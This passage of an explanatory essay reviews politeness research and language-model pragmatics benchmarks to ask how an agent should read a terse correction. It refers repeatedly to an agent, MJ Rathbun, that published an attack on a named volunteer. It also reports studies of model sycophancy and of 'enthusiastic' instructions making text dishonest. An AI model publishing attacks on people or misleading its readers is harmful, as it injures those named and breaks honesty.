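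Power alone affects people's politeness less than one might expect. Soubki and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia, where administrators can block other editors and delete pages. They labelled 1,850 sentences from editors' discussions by hand, trained a language model to recognise threats to face and other face acts, and ran it over about 1.3 million sentences, alongside an existing tool that scores politeness. Administrators wrote polite messages 5% less often than other editors. They thanked and apologised less, as the theory predicts, but they weren't impolite more often. The labels were far from perfect, and the model was worse at recognising criticism and disagreement than requests. Even so, a difference this small gives no reason to think that people stop being polite when they have power over others.

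Whether the listener is a machine may matter more. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) analysed 30 conversations in which people followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant secretly played by a person. They coded every request, thank-you and apology and grouped the users by their habits. Sixteen were "hyper-efficient" users who typed "next" to move on and rarely softened anything. Six asked many questions and were moderately polite, seven were regularly polite, and one was so polite that they apologised to the assistant. The paper also cites earlier research in which people softened their requests to humans but not to systems.

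The recipe study fits the prediction of bluntness for about half the users, but it concerns requests for help, not criticism. It also shows that a short message can be clear. "Next" is clear because the recipe determines the next step, whereas nothing comparable tells an agent what "more professional" requires.

A further argument is that face is the wrong idea for machines altogether. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues, 2022) gives four reasons: face may be too strong a notion for dealings with a computer, the strategies for saving it are all verbal, it may vary between cultures, and the theory is too complicated to turn into design rules. The paper's aim is to find principles for designing polite software, so the second and fourth reasons have little bearing on how operators write. The first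 is relevant, but the paper asserts it without testing it.

Elsweiler and colleagues also report evidence that points the other way. In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that people treated a computer more politely because they hesitated to hurt its feelings. Nass and Youngme Moon later suggested that people learn social rules so thoroughly that they keep applying them where the reasons for them no longer hold. If so, an operator may be tactful out of habit, even with an agent that has no face. Elsweiler and colleagues also mention that people were more likely to describe themselves as polite towards more advanced AI systems.

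An agent should therefore expect most operators to be brief and a sizeable minority to be polite. MJ Rathbun's operator is clearly one of the brief ones. They wrote "you respond, dont ask me", which shows no concern for the agent's feelings, so they probably used mild wording to save effort rather than to be tactful.

### How much a mild phrase should reassure

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act model in 2012. It gives hearers a way to calculate how far a mild phrase should lower their estimate of the fault, which neither Grice nor Brown and Levinson did. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model in three steps.

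The first step imagines a literal listener, who knows only which utterances are true in which situations. Hearing an utterance u, this listener rules out every situation s in which u is false:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, and T is 1 if the utterance is true in that situation and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

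The second step is a speaker who knows the situation and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it cheaply:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L0(s | u) − C(u)))

C measures the effort an utterance takes, based on its length, for example. The number α sets how consistently the speaker chooses the best utterance. When α is 1 and two utterances take equal effort, the speaker chooses one twice as often as the other if it is twice as likely to work.

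In the third step, a pragmatic listener works backwards from what this speaker would have said:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

Scontras and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a speaker uses one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If the word is "blue", a literal listener gives each blue object a 50% chance. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which works every time, whereas "blue" works half the time, so that speaker says "blue" only one time in three. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits only that object, and says "blue" one time in two. The pragmatic listener compares 1/2 with 1/3 and gives the blue square a 60% chance.

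Prior knowledge can reverse this. If the listener already thought the circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, the circle would still be the better guess.

The same reasoning applies to a correction. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be mild or serious, and the operator can write "more professional", which fits both, or "unacceptable", which fits only a serious fault. If the fault is mild, the operator has to write "more professional", because "unacceptable" would be false. If it is serious, a literal listener would judge it correctly every time from "unacceptable" but only half the time from "more professional". With α at 1 and equal costs, the operator therefore writes "more professional" for one serious fault in three.

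In a hypothetical set of 600 corrections, 300 concern mild faults and 300 concern serious ones. All the corrections about mild faults say "more professional", as do 100 of those about serious faults. When an agent reads "more professional", the chance that the fault is serious is therefore 100 in 400, or 25%.

If the operator softens serious criticism more often, the phrase is weaker evidence that a fault is minor. When they use it for four in five serious faults, 240 of 540 such messages are about serious faults, or 44%. When they always use it, the figure is 300 of 600, or 50%. This was the agent's starting estimate, so a habitually terse operator's wording doesn't change it.

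The even odds were only for illustration. An agent that has just published an attack on a named volunteer has good reason to think the fault is serious before it reads the operator's feedback. The last column shows the result if the agent starts with a 90% probability that the fault is serious.

| How often the operator uses the mild phrase for a serious fault | Chance that the fault is serious, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
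|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 25% | 75% |
| Four times in five | 44% | 88% |
| Always | 50% | 90% |

The operator's reason for choosing the mild phrase doesn't affect these figures. Either tact or laziness could bring the rate to four in five. In the speaker formula, adding about 2.1 to the cost of "unacceptable", perhaps because the word would call for an explanation, produces that rate. The agent needs to know how often this operator uses mild words for serious faults, and the reason is useful only for estimating that.

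In this example, a mild phrase can never make a serious fault more likely than it was before. That seems wrong for some understatements, because the example ignores the faults an operator chooses not to mention. Suppose the operator ignores four mild faults in five but comments on every serious one, always in the same mild words. Of the original 600 cases, the agent would then receive messages about 300 serious faults and only 60 mild ones, so any message would mean an 83% chance of a serious fault. MJ Rathbun's operator usually left the agent to respond as it liked, so the fact that they commented on its behaviour at all may have been better evidence of severity than the words they used.

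To use this, an agent has to know the operator's habits, which its files may not record. The basic model also assumes that the speaker knows the situation. Scontras and colleagues describe a more general version for speakers who are unsure, in which the words reflect what the speaker believes. If the operator hadn't read the post, the agent had a better idea of its severity than they did.

### Wanting to be kind and wanting to look kind

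In the basic model, the speaker wants only to inform the listener with little effort. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) adds two more goals. In its example, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann may want to give Bob accurate information, to make him feel good, or to be seen as someone who cares about both.

The simpler of their two speakers has only the first two goals and trades them off with a weight φ between 0 and 1:

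U(u; s; φ) = φ × ln L0(s | u) + (1 − φ) × E(V) − C(u)

E(V) is how good the hearer would feel on average after taking the utterance literally. In the two-phrase example, suppose a mild fault has a value of 1 to the hearer and a serious fault has a value of 0. An operator who cares only about informing has a φ of 1 and uses the mild phrase for a third of serious faults, as before. An operator who cares equally about kindness uses it for 48% of them. If an agent initially considers mild and serious faults equally likely, then after hearing the mild phrase from this second operator it should put the chance of a serious fault at 32% instead of 25%.

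A listener who knows that a speaker may want to be both accurate and kind has to work out the speaker's motive and the facts together. If Ann calls Bob's poem "amazing", he can't tell whether it was good or she was being nice. Kindness wouldn't explain calling it "terrible", so in that case he could be fairly sure that it was terrible. Harsh corrections are easier to interpret than gentle ones for the same reason.

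The more sophisticated speaker also considers what the listener will conclude about her. According to the model, a speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind about a bad poem should say something like "it wasn't terrible". This suggests that she cared about both honesty and kindness, because it is less informative than the truth but doesn't flatter the poet as much as a lie would.

Yoon and colleagues tested this on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenarios that gave a speaker's true opinion of a piece of work, from zero to three hearts, and her goal, which was to be informative, to be kind, or both. They then chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was bad, participants chose "It wasn't" more often if the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind than if she had only one of those goals.

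The researchers compared versions of the model with different goals. The version with all three goals accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, the version without the kindness goal for 96%, and the version with only the information goal for 83%. The top two were close, but a stricter comparison, which penalises models flexible enough to fit almost anything, favoured the full version by a factor of at least 50,000. Only the full version reproduced people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work deserved no hearts.

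When Ann was supposed to be both kind and informative, the fitted weights were 0.11 for actual kindness, 0.36 for information and 0.54 for the wish to appear a certain way, even though nobody had told participants that Ann cared how she looked. The experiment was artificial, with eight possible answers and an imaginary speaker, but it suggests that much softening has to do with the speaker's own image. An operator alone with a program would have little reason to soften criticism for that purpose, unless they care how they appear to the program or expect others to read the exchange.

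Yoon and colleagues also doubt that deniability explains most politeness. Deniability protects a speaker from a hearer with conflicting interests, yet people are often most polite to friends. The researchers accept that deniability probably matters more where there is real conflict. This seems fair, and it means deniability may play a role when an operator has outsiders to worry about.

The form of a softened criticism can have its own conventional meaning. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a well-known asymmetry in which "you don't look happy" usually means the person looks sad, but hearers take "you don't look sad" to mean something in between. By that pattern, "that wasn't professional" would mean the conduct was fairly bad. "You should act more professional" contains no negation, so the pattern doesn't help the agent judge how bad the conduct was.

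### How well hearers see through tact

People take politeness into account when they interpret criticism, though not reliably. *When some is actually all* (Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert, 2009) studied the word "some". Listeners usually take "some people left" to mean not everyone left, because a speaker who knew everyone had left should have said so. But a speaker might say "some" to spare the listener's feelings.

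In the first of three experiments, 53 students in Toulouse imagined that the five other members of their poetry club had discussed their poem, or read a similar story about a cooking club. A member then told them that some people had loved it, or that some had hated it. The students had to say whether it was possible that everyone had loved or hated it. After "some people loved your poem", 83% said no, compared with 58% after "some people hated your poem". Fourteen students ruled out "everyone" only after the compliment, and one did so only after the criticism.

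This could have had nothing to do with politeness, because a poet who hears that some people hated a poem may not care whether the rest did too. To test that possibility, 120 students in Durham took part in a second experiment. They rated how likely a speaker was to say "some" when she knew exactly how many of six people had loved or hated something. If the students had cooked the chili or organised the trip themselves, their average rating for using "some" to mean all six rose from 4.1 out of 10 for "loved" to 5.6 for "hated". If a stranger was responsible, it rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, a difference that could easily be chance. The statistical evidence that the two increases differed was borderline, but the pattern fits the politeness explanation.

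In the third experiment, 50 students judged the speaker. Averaged over compliments and criticisms, they rated a speaker who said "some" 7.1 for precision when three out of six people had loved or hated something, and 3.0 when all six had. Kindness ratings depended on whether the remark was a compliment or a criticism. Students rated a speaker who said that some people had hated something 5.7 for kindness when three of the six had, and 7.3 when all six had. So they recognised softened criticism as imprecise but still thought it considerate.

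These experiments don't measure misreading directly, because the first story never revealed what the club thought. They do show that people interpret the same polite criticism differently. The 58% would have been wrong if everyone had hated the poem, and those who suspected the worst would have been wrong if only two people had. An agent can likewise underestimate a fault by taking a tactful operator literally, or exaggerate a small complaint by assuming that a blunt operator is being tactful.

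Seeing through tact also takes effort. *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts* reports a follow-up that measured response times and gave people a second task to occupy them. Criticism made them more open to the idea that "some" meant everyone, but it also made that interpretation slower and harder to reach. Mazzarella et al. instead think people understand the sentence at normal speed and then take longer to decide whether to accept it.

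Bonnefon and colleagues point out a problem here for Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, in which hearers stop at the first interpretation that is relevant enough. Sperber and Wilson revised the theory in 1995 to allow for what a speaker is willing to say. In Grice's example, the speaker who said only that a friend lived in the south of France might know the town but not want to visit him. Under the revised theory, "some people hated your poem" can be the best way to convey that everyone did, but it is also still the best way to convey that only some did. The theory has to explain why hearers would pass over the easier reading, and Bonnefon and colleagues could find only an ad hoc answer. An agent deciding whether the operator meant "soften your tone" or "withdraw the post" has much the same difficulty, since the operator's five words would be a sensible way to ask for either.

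This kind of softening is common. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an analysis of taped American conversations in which four in ten uses of words such as "possibly" served to protect someone's face rather than to express doubt. A listener who took every "possibly" literally would often misjudge how sure the speaker was.

### Critics who think they have been clear

Studies of feedback come closer to the operator's situation, because the critic wants the other person to change something. *Sugaring the pill* (Hyland and Hyland, 2001) examined the written comments that two teachers gave to students of English as a second language over a whole course. Praise was the most frequent kind of comment, but the teachers often used it to soften criticism rather than to respond to good work. They also hedged, phrased suggestions as questions and presented criticism as personal opinion. Hyland and Hyland interviewed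 the teachers, had them think aloud as they wrote, and found cases in which students failed to understand a comment because it was so indirect. The study shows how such failures happen, but it can't show how common they are because it covered only two teachers and their students were reading in a second language.

The teachers had good reason to soften their comments. Treglia (2008), who studied feedback in first-year writing classes, found that many students felt discouraged by instructions that showed no trust in their ability to revise. A teacher who softens a comment makes it somewhat less clear in order to keep the student working, but an operator has no obvious need to do this with an agent.

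Tact was also the usual explanation for unclear criticism at work until Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018) argued in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* that managers often believe they have been clear when they haven't. People preoccupied with their own thoughts and feelings tend to overestimate how visible these are to others, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency.

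INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers self sabotage when giving negative feedback* gives the example of a manager whose employee keeps missing deadlines. She tells him that she is pleased with his progress but would like him to work on his time management. She believes she has told him that his lateness is hurting the whole department and that deadlines are not optional. He concludes that he is doing well enough apart from a few minor issues.

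Schaerer and colleagues ran six studies with 1,883 participants, using real appraisals in one organisation and role plays with students and online volunteers. *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?* (Schaerer and Swaab, 2019) describes several of them. In one, 566 employees at a multinational nonprofit rated how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and 173 managers predicted their ratings. The employees had taken the feedback more positively than their managers expected, and the gap widened as the feedback became more negative, which is when a misunderstanding would do most harm.

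Across their studies, including 11 that they had not published separately, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. This moderate effect is large enough to matter in an organisation that gives thousands of appraisals, but not so large that employees misunderstand most criticism. It measures the gap between two sets of ratings, so it can't be converted into the share of corrections that employees misread.

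This explanation fits operators better than concern for face, because it doesn't require them to care about the agent's feelings. Schaerer and colleagues traced the illusion to a lack of motivation to be accurate. Managers with many other demands on them didn't stop to consider how their words would sound, so they expressed themselves less directly. An operator who supervises an agent as little as possible is in a similar position. If MJ Rathbun's operator had read the attack, they may well have thought "more professional" could only refer to it. But unlike the managers in these studies, this operator may not have known what they were criticising. The studies also involved only human listeners, and an operator may overestimate a program's understanding by a larger or smaller margin than a person's.

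The gap closed quite easily. In one role play, 117 MBA students acted as managers and reviewed people from an online panel. The researchers warned some of the managers beforehand that employees were unlikely to see the evaluation as they did, and in that group the gap disappeared. It also disappeared in another study when the employee began by asking the manager to be as accurate as possible. In a third, managers communicated more accurately when they stood to earn $10 if the employee correctly estimated their own rating. The managers were evidently already able to be clear. MJ Rathbun could also have asked its operator to be as accurate as possible, but the operator's standing instructions discouraged it from asking questions.

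## Tests of whether language models grasp implied meaning

People misread softened criticism often enough that a language model can't be expected to read it perfectly. Operators need to know whether models do about as well as people would, and researchers have been testing this since the early 2020s. Most of the tests use multiple-choice questions about short invented stories. These are easy to score, but answering them is very different from interpreting a five-word message in the middle of a task.

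### Early comparisons with people

Laura Ruis and colleagues, in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2023), tested language models on exchanges much like Searle's example of the student who turns down a film. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party, Juan answers that he has to work, and the model has to complete a sentence about what he means. The model passed if it gave "no" a higher probability than "yes". The results depended on how developers had fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on selected examples after they have learned from a large body of text.

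A multiple-choice test can show what a model understood when it got the answer wrong, which a yes-or-no test can't. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven models and 374 people on seven kinds of material, including indirect requests, deceits, irony and breaches of Grice's maxims. In one item, a woman gestures towards the full garbage bag as her husband is leaving and asks whether he is going out. The possible answers are that she wants him to take out the garbage, wants to know his plans, wants him to bring friends over, or wants to see more of him at home. The first is correct, the second is the literal reading, and the last two are meant to catch a model that merely matches words or associations.

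The smallest models did no better than guessing. The best models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, came close to people on some tasks. They did worst on humour, irony and the maxims, where a speaker breaks some expectation. When they were wrong, they mostly chose the literal answer. An agent that made this mistake would take "you should act more professional" as an opinion, agree with it and carry on as before.

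Hu and colleagues then removed the stories, leaving only the remark and the question. People and models both lost the most accuracy on irony, followed by deceits and the maxims, and lost less on indirect requests. Evidently the wording alone is enough to identify many requests, probably including the operator's remark to MJ Rathbun.

In a further experiment, the researchers shuffled the words of the stories, and the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks. Even with the intact stories, then, the models may have relied more on which words appeared than on who had done what to whom. The researchers expected people to struggle with the shuffled stories but didn't test this.

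### Requests that depend on the scene

Models have improved a good deal since then. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that can interpret pictures, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores below probably understate what the best systems can now do.

Each item shows a scene and a remark by someone in it, and the model chooses the speaker's purpose from four options. There are 45 items in English and 57 in Korean. The researchers sorted the remarks into three levels of indirectness. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 at each level.

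| How the speaker asks | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional form | "Can you open the window?" | 93% | 100% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 100% | 86% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 70% | 75% |

Overall, Gemini 3 scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean, and GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%. All eight models typically erred by treating a request as a plain description of the scene. "You should act more professional" is probably closest to a strong hint, because it mentions the kind of change the speaker wants. These results suggest that a recent model would rarely miss that the operator was asking for something.

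The test is less informative about whether a model would know what to do. To check that models were using the pictures, Kim and colleagues paired each remark with a picture from a different item. In English, Gemini 3 fell from 42 correct answers out of 45 to 36, and GPT-5.2 fell from 37 to 33. The drop shows that the pictures helped, as the researchers say. But a model that gets 36 of 45 right with the wrong pictures must be getting most of what it needs from the remark and the four options. MJ Rathbun's operator supplied no options, so the agent would have had to come up with "withdraw the post" on its own.

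Some of the scenes show a supervisor and a subordinate, but the paper doesn't score them separately. Even a separate score would be weak evidence of how well models understand criticism, because all the remarks in the paper are indirect requests.

### The feeling behind a remark

*CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of an employee listening to a dissatisfied boss. It contains 300 scenarios, each with a few sentences of background, a speaker and a listener whose relative power is stated, and one ambiguous remark. The remarks fall into five groups of 60: sarcasm, mixed signals, passive aggression, deflection and "strategic politeness", in which courtesy covers a criticism, as in "That's certainly one approach". The model reads each scenario as an outsider and picks which of eight emotions the speaker most likely feels.

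The best of seven models, Llama-3.1-70B, chose the official answer 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The models averaged 20%, whether or not they were asked to reason step by step. The paper compares the best score with 54% for people and concludes that models miss most of what people pick up.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. Three students labelled each scenario, and the 54% is the share of scenarios in which exactly two of them chose the same emotion, not how often people were right. All three agreed in another 14%, and they gave three different answers in the remaining 31%. On average, the students matched the official answer 61% of the time, but their own votes had largely decided that answer.

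A fairer figure is how often one student agreed with another, which can be calculated from the published counts. Three students make three pairs per scenario, or 900 pairs in all. The 43 unanimous scenarios contribute 129 agreeing pairs and the 163 scenarios with a two-to-one vote contribute one each, so 292 of the 900 pairs agreed, or 32%. A new student would probably match the official answer somewhat more often, since a majority vote varies less than one person's opinion. People seem to be better than these models at the task, but by much less than the 29 points that Chun and colleagues report.

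Agreement was also low on a standard measure, Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.06 for deflection to 0.25 for sarcasm. The researchers argue that such remarks have several reasonable readings, and there is some support for this. In 38 of the 94 scenarios where all three students chose different emotions, they still agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and nearly always it was unpleasant. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the students had no practice round with feedback, and because an introductory overview described the task partly in terms of the listener's feelings instead of the speaker's.

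The models' scores also depend on how they formatted their answers. The scoring program counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't read the format, which happened with 37% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28% of those from GPT-5-mini. Among readable answers, Gemini's accuracy rises from 13% to about 21%, and GPT-5-mini's rises from 19% to about 26%, slightly above the top-ranked model's.

A model can also interpret a remark correctly and still choose the wrong emotion. In one scenario, a programmer accidentally deletes most of a day's work and a teammate says, "Well, that went... great." All three students chose sadness. A model that chose anger would have scored nothing, even though it had recognised the sarcasm and the complaint. Such errors may have been fairly common, because the students agreed most on the sarcastic scenarios and the models did worst on them, scoring 15%.

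In 61 of the scenarios, the speaker has more power than the listener, as when a boss talks to an employee or a parent to a child. Chun and colleagues recommend breaking results down by power but don't do so themselves. Such a breakdown might not be very informative, because with 61 items and a score near 25%, chance alone could move the result by about 11 points in either direction.

Even an agent that scored perfectly would learn only a little of what it needs from vague feedback. It could tell that the operator was angry rather than mildly disappointed, which would help it judge how serious the fault was, but it would still have to work out which act the operator was angry about and whether an apology was enough.

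### Placing a remark on a scale

"More professional" also raises a question of degree, and models seem to do better on this. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which a speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and a listener uses the clue to guess the number. In one example, 0 is hot and 100 is cold. For a target of 70, one person gave the clue "Early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.

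The researchers collected clues for 100 targets, kept the best clue for each and gathered 40 human guesses per clue. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people did. In most model families, the best model's guesses also had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. So a good model can place a phrase on a scale fairly accurately, for a wide range of everyday qualities.

The game is only partly like a correction, because its speaker chooses a clue to convey a particular amount, while an operator who writes "more professional" may have no amount in mind. The models' guesses also varied less than people's. An agent that is about as accurate as a person but less aware of other possibilities would be more likely to act on its first interpretation of a correction, even when it is wrong.

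### When the model has to respond

In all of these tests, the model interprets a remark without having to act on it. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) addressed the remarks to the model itself. They wrote 30 messages of the sort people send to chatbots and sorted them by whether the sender implicitly wanted information, wanted guidance (as in "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing"), or mainly wanted to express a feeling.

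First, 51 people and five models sorted the messages. GPT-4o gave the most common human answer for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22 and GPT-3.5 for 10. People often disagreed here too, with about 72% choosing the most common answer on a typical message.

The researchers then had models reply to the messages, with and without a short definition of the type of intention behind each one. In ratings by 84 people, the replies written with the definition scored higher for relevance and quality. For messages seeking guidance, quality rose by 0.4 on a five-point scale. In a third experiment, 29 people compared pairs of replies and preferred the one written with the definition 68% of the time, but the researchers had chosen pairs whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points.

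The improvement suggests that the models weren't making full use of the intention on their own. They may still have recognised it, since a model can recognise what someone wants and not act on it. All the models were also old by the standards of late 2026. The result is still encouraging for operators, because a few words about the kind of response wanted made a visible difference. An operator who tells an agent "you should act more professional" could similarly add "this is about what you already posted".

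How a model judges answers to a question can also differ from how it answers the question itself. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested models both as "listeners", which judge whether an answer is appropriate, and as "speakers", which produce one. One task used questions with a false assumption. For example, a good answer to a question about the age of the present king of France points out that there is no such king. The small model Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in only 2% of its own answers to one set of German questions, but judged answers correctly more than 30% of the time.

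An operator's correction can also rest on a mistake. If an operator writes "stop emailing customers twice" and the agent has emailed each customer only once, the agent should say so before changing anything. A model might accept such a mistake from its own operator even if it could spot the same mistake in a conversation it wasn't part of.

The other two tasks required models to choose between words such as "the" and "a", or to complete a logical deduction. Across 14 models, many of the smaller ones were better at judging than at answering, but the newest were not. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but were 14 and 18 points less accurate when judging sentences. GPT-5 also made no errors on the deductions, whether answering or judging. Judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict answering it correctly. GPT-4o, for example, chose the right word for 64% of the items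 it had judged correctly and for all of those it had misjudged.

Sieker and Zarrieß warn that their results may not extend to implicature, which they didn't test. Their "listener" also judges an answer instead of working out what a speaker meant. The study is therefore no evidence that agents understand corrections better than they carry them out. But given its results, it is unsafe to assume that a model that chooses the right interpretation in a multiple-choice test would also act on it.

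### How models soften their own criticism

A model needs to know how people actually soften criticism to judge how strongly a mild phrase suggests that little is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models give criticism rather than receive it.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which a speaker chooses between phrases such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". They gave the scenarios to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, replaced the original hearts with one to five stars, and fitted the same polite-speech model to the answers. One of that model's parameters, φ, represents how the speaker wants to appear to balance kindness and information, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information.

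For people, φ, which is higher when speakers favour being informative over being kind, was 0.49 when the goal was to be informative, 0.37 when it was to be kind and 0.36 when it was to be both. Language models given the same goals shifted in the same general direction but much further. Without a stated goal, the models favoured being informative, and letting them reason before answering raised φ by about another 0.2. A small amount of reasoning had about the same effect as a moderate amount.

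When told to make someone feel good, the models matched a pattern the researchers had expected of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The weight on how the speaker appears went up, while the weights on being informative and on actually pleasing the listener were low. The researchers also followed two smaller models through eight versions of a common kind of training on preferred answers. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the training examples.

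Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models a similar multiple-choice test and then let them write freely. On the multiple-choice test, people spread their choices over several phrases, while models nearly always settled on one. When the goal was only to be informative about bad work, people often chose "It was bad", but models sometimes still softened the criticism.

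In the second part, 156 people and three models wrote feedback in their own words, and another 156 people compared the results, preferring the models' feedback 66% of the time. But the models used more hedges and indirect phrasing than people did, even when praising good work, where people offered more plain compliments. Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers could take hedged praise for veiled criticism.

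If a model expected operators to soften their criticism as much as it softens its own, it would tend to look for serious faults behind mild words. It would then overreact to a terse operator with a minor complaint. This is only a guess, and neither study tested it. The differences Sieker and Zarrieß found between judging and answering are a reason to be cautious about it.

### What a test of corrections would need

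None of these studies reports how well models understand criticism from a superior, and none has a superior criticise something the model did. The table compares the tests of understanding by the model's role and by who decides the right answer.

| Test | The model's part | What it produces | Who or what decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Observer | A choice of meanings | The experts who wrote the items |
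| Kim and colleagues | Observer | A choice of purposes | The designers, checked by native speakers and linguists |
| Chun and colleagues | Observer | One of eight emotions | Three students, with an adjudicator when they split |
| *On the Same Wavelength?* | Listener | A number | The target the speaker was trying to convey |
| Hota and Jokinen | Observer, then addressee | A label, then a reply | The most common human label, then readers' ratings |
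| Sieker and Zarrieß | Judge, then respondent | A verdict, then an answer | Human labels, or rules of language and logic |

The party game is the only test whose correct answers come from what a real speaker was trying to convey. This is essential for testing corrections, because the intended constraint is whatever the operator had in mind, and three onlookers could agree on something else. Chun and colleagues mention a precedent in iSarcasm, a collection of about 4,500 items whose writers said whether they were being sarcastic.

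A test of corrections could work the same way. People would direct an agent through real tasks and correct it in their own words whenever they disliked what it did. Before sending each correction, they would privately write down the fault, how serious it was, the standard they wanted, what the agent should do about the damage and how widely the correction applied. They would also need the option to write "nothing in particular", so that a model doesn't lose marks for missing a remedy the operator never had in mind.

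The test should also give the model the same feedback after different events. Suppose "be more professional" follows a string of swear words in one version, a public accusation against a volunteer in another and a sloppy report in a third. A model that responds to all three by writing more formally has responded to the word "professional" but not to what happened. To find out whether the model treats a superior's criticism differently, the researchers would send it the same words from the operator, a colleague and a stranger.

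The test would need to score what the agent does next, not only a label or a reply. The agent would keep its tools and go on working, and the researchers would check whether the accusation was still online, how the agent treated the next person who rejected its code, and whether it had stopped raising legitimate objections. They should also count overreactions as failures, or an agent could pass by deleting everything and apologising to everyone.

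People would also have to take the test, with the same files and short message as the agent, to show how much of an operator's intention anyone could recover. The low agreement in CEI suggests that people may fall well short of recovering all of it. If so, a model that recovered half the intended remedies might be doing as well as could be expected.

The test would also need to be bigger than most of these tests. With about 400 corrections from superiors, the margin of error on a single score would be five points. Comparing them with corrections from colleagues would take about 400 more, and even then a difference of less than seven points could be due to chance.

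## What models change when told to be "more" of something

When an operator tells an agent to "be more professional", the instruction changes the model's output. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) calls this change the phrase's operational semantics. It may differ from the dictionary meaning and from what the operator expected. A model that picks the right meaning of "professional" in a multiple-choice test may still do something else when the word is an instruction.

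### Finding words with surprising effects

Jones and colleagues built a method called TED (thesaurus error detector) to find phrases whose effect on a model would surprise the people using them. TED compares two thesauruses, or records of which phrases are similar, to find where they disagree. It derives one from the model and the other from people's expectations.

1. **Collect examples.** The model answers 100 ethical questions and then edits each answer to fit a phrase, such as "more enthusiastic".

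2. **Turn the phrase into a vector.** A model converts each piece of its prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers take a plain prompt that asks only for an edit, and calculate which small change to its embedding would do most to make the enthusiastic version more likely. They average the result over the 100 questions:

   v(w) = average of ∇ log p(o | x)

Here x is the plain prompt, o is the output the model wrote for the phrase w, and p is the probability of getting o from x. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises p fastest.

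3. **Compare phrases.** Two phrases have similar effects if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the researchers counted 0.98 or more as similar and anything below −0.5 as dissimilar.

4. **Ask people.** Annotators say whether someone who edits a text to have one quality should expect it to gain another. Ten people judged 1,260 pairs, three people to a pair, and the researchers kept only unanimous verdicts. They also had GPT-4 predict what people would expect, which was cheaper.

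5. **Look for clashes.** There are two kinds, shown in the table.

| | People expect the second quality | People would be surprised by it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's vectors are similar** | No clash | Unexpected side effect: "enthusiastic" text becomes more dishonest |
| **The model's vectors are dissimilar** | Inadequate update: "thorough" text doesn't become more detailed | No clash |

The vectors only predict a clash, so the researchers tested a random sample of the predictions on 100 new prompts each. For each prompt, the model wrote a plain and a styled response, and GPT-4 either chose which was, for example, more dishonest or declined to choose.

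Asking Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" article or report made it more dishonest in 97% of cases. Editing answers to be "humorous" made them more demeaning in 100% of cases according to the main text, but the detailed results give 99% for Llama and 100% for Mistral 7B. Both Llama results came from the version in which GPT-4 predicted people's expectations. With human annotators, the side effects that TED flagged for Llama appeared 80% of the time when it wrote new text and 86% when it edited. Pairs that people would also find surprising, but that the researchers picked without using the vectors, appeared 48% and 43% of the time.

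GPT-4 was comparing two texts, so 97% doesn't mean that nearly every enthusiastic article contained a lie. In one example, the enthusiastic article announced that the James Webb Space Telescope had found water vapour on Mars and that this might be a sign of life, while the plain one soberly described the telescope's work. The writing prompts also told the model to make the text "maximally" enthusiastic, which is more than an operator asks for by writing "more".

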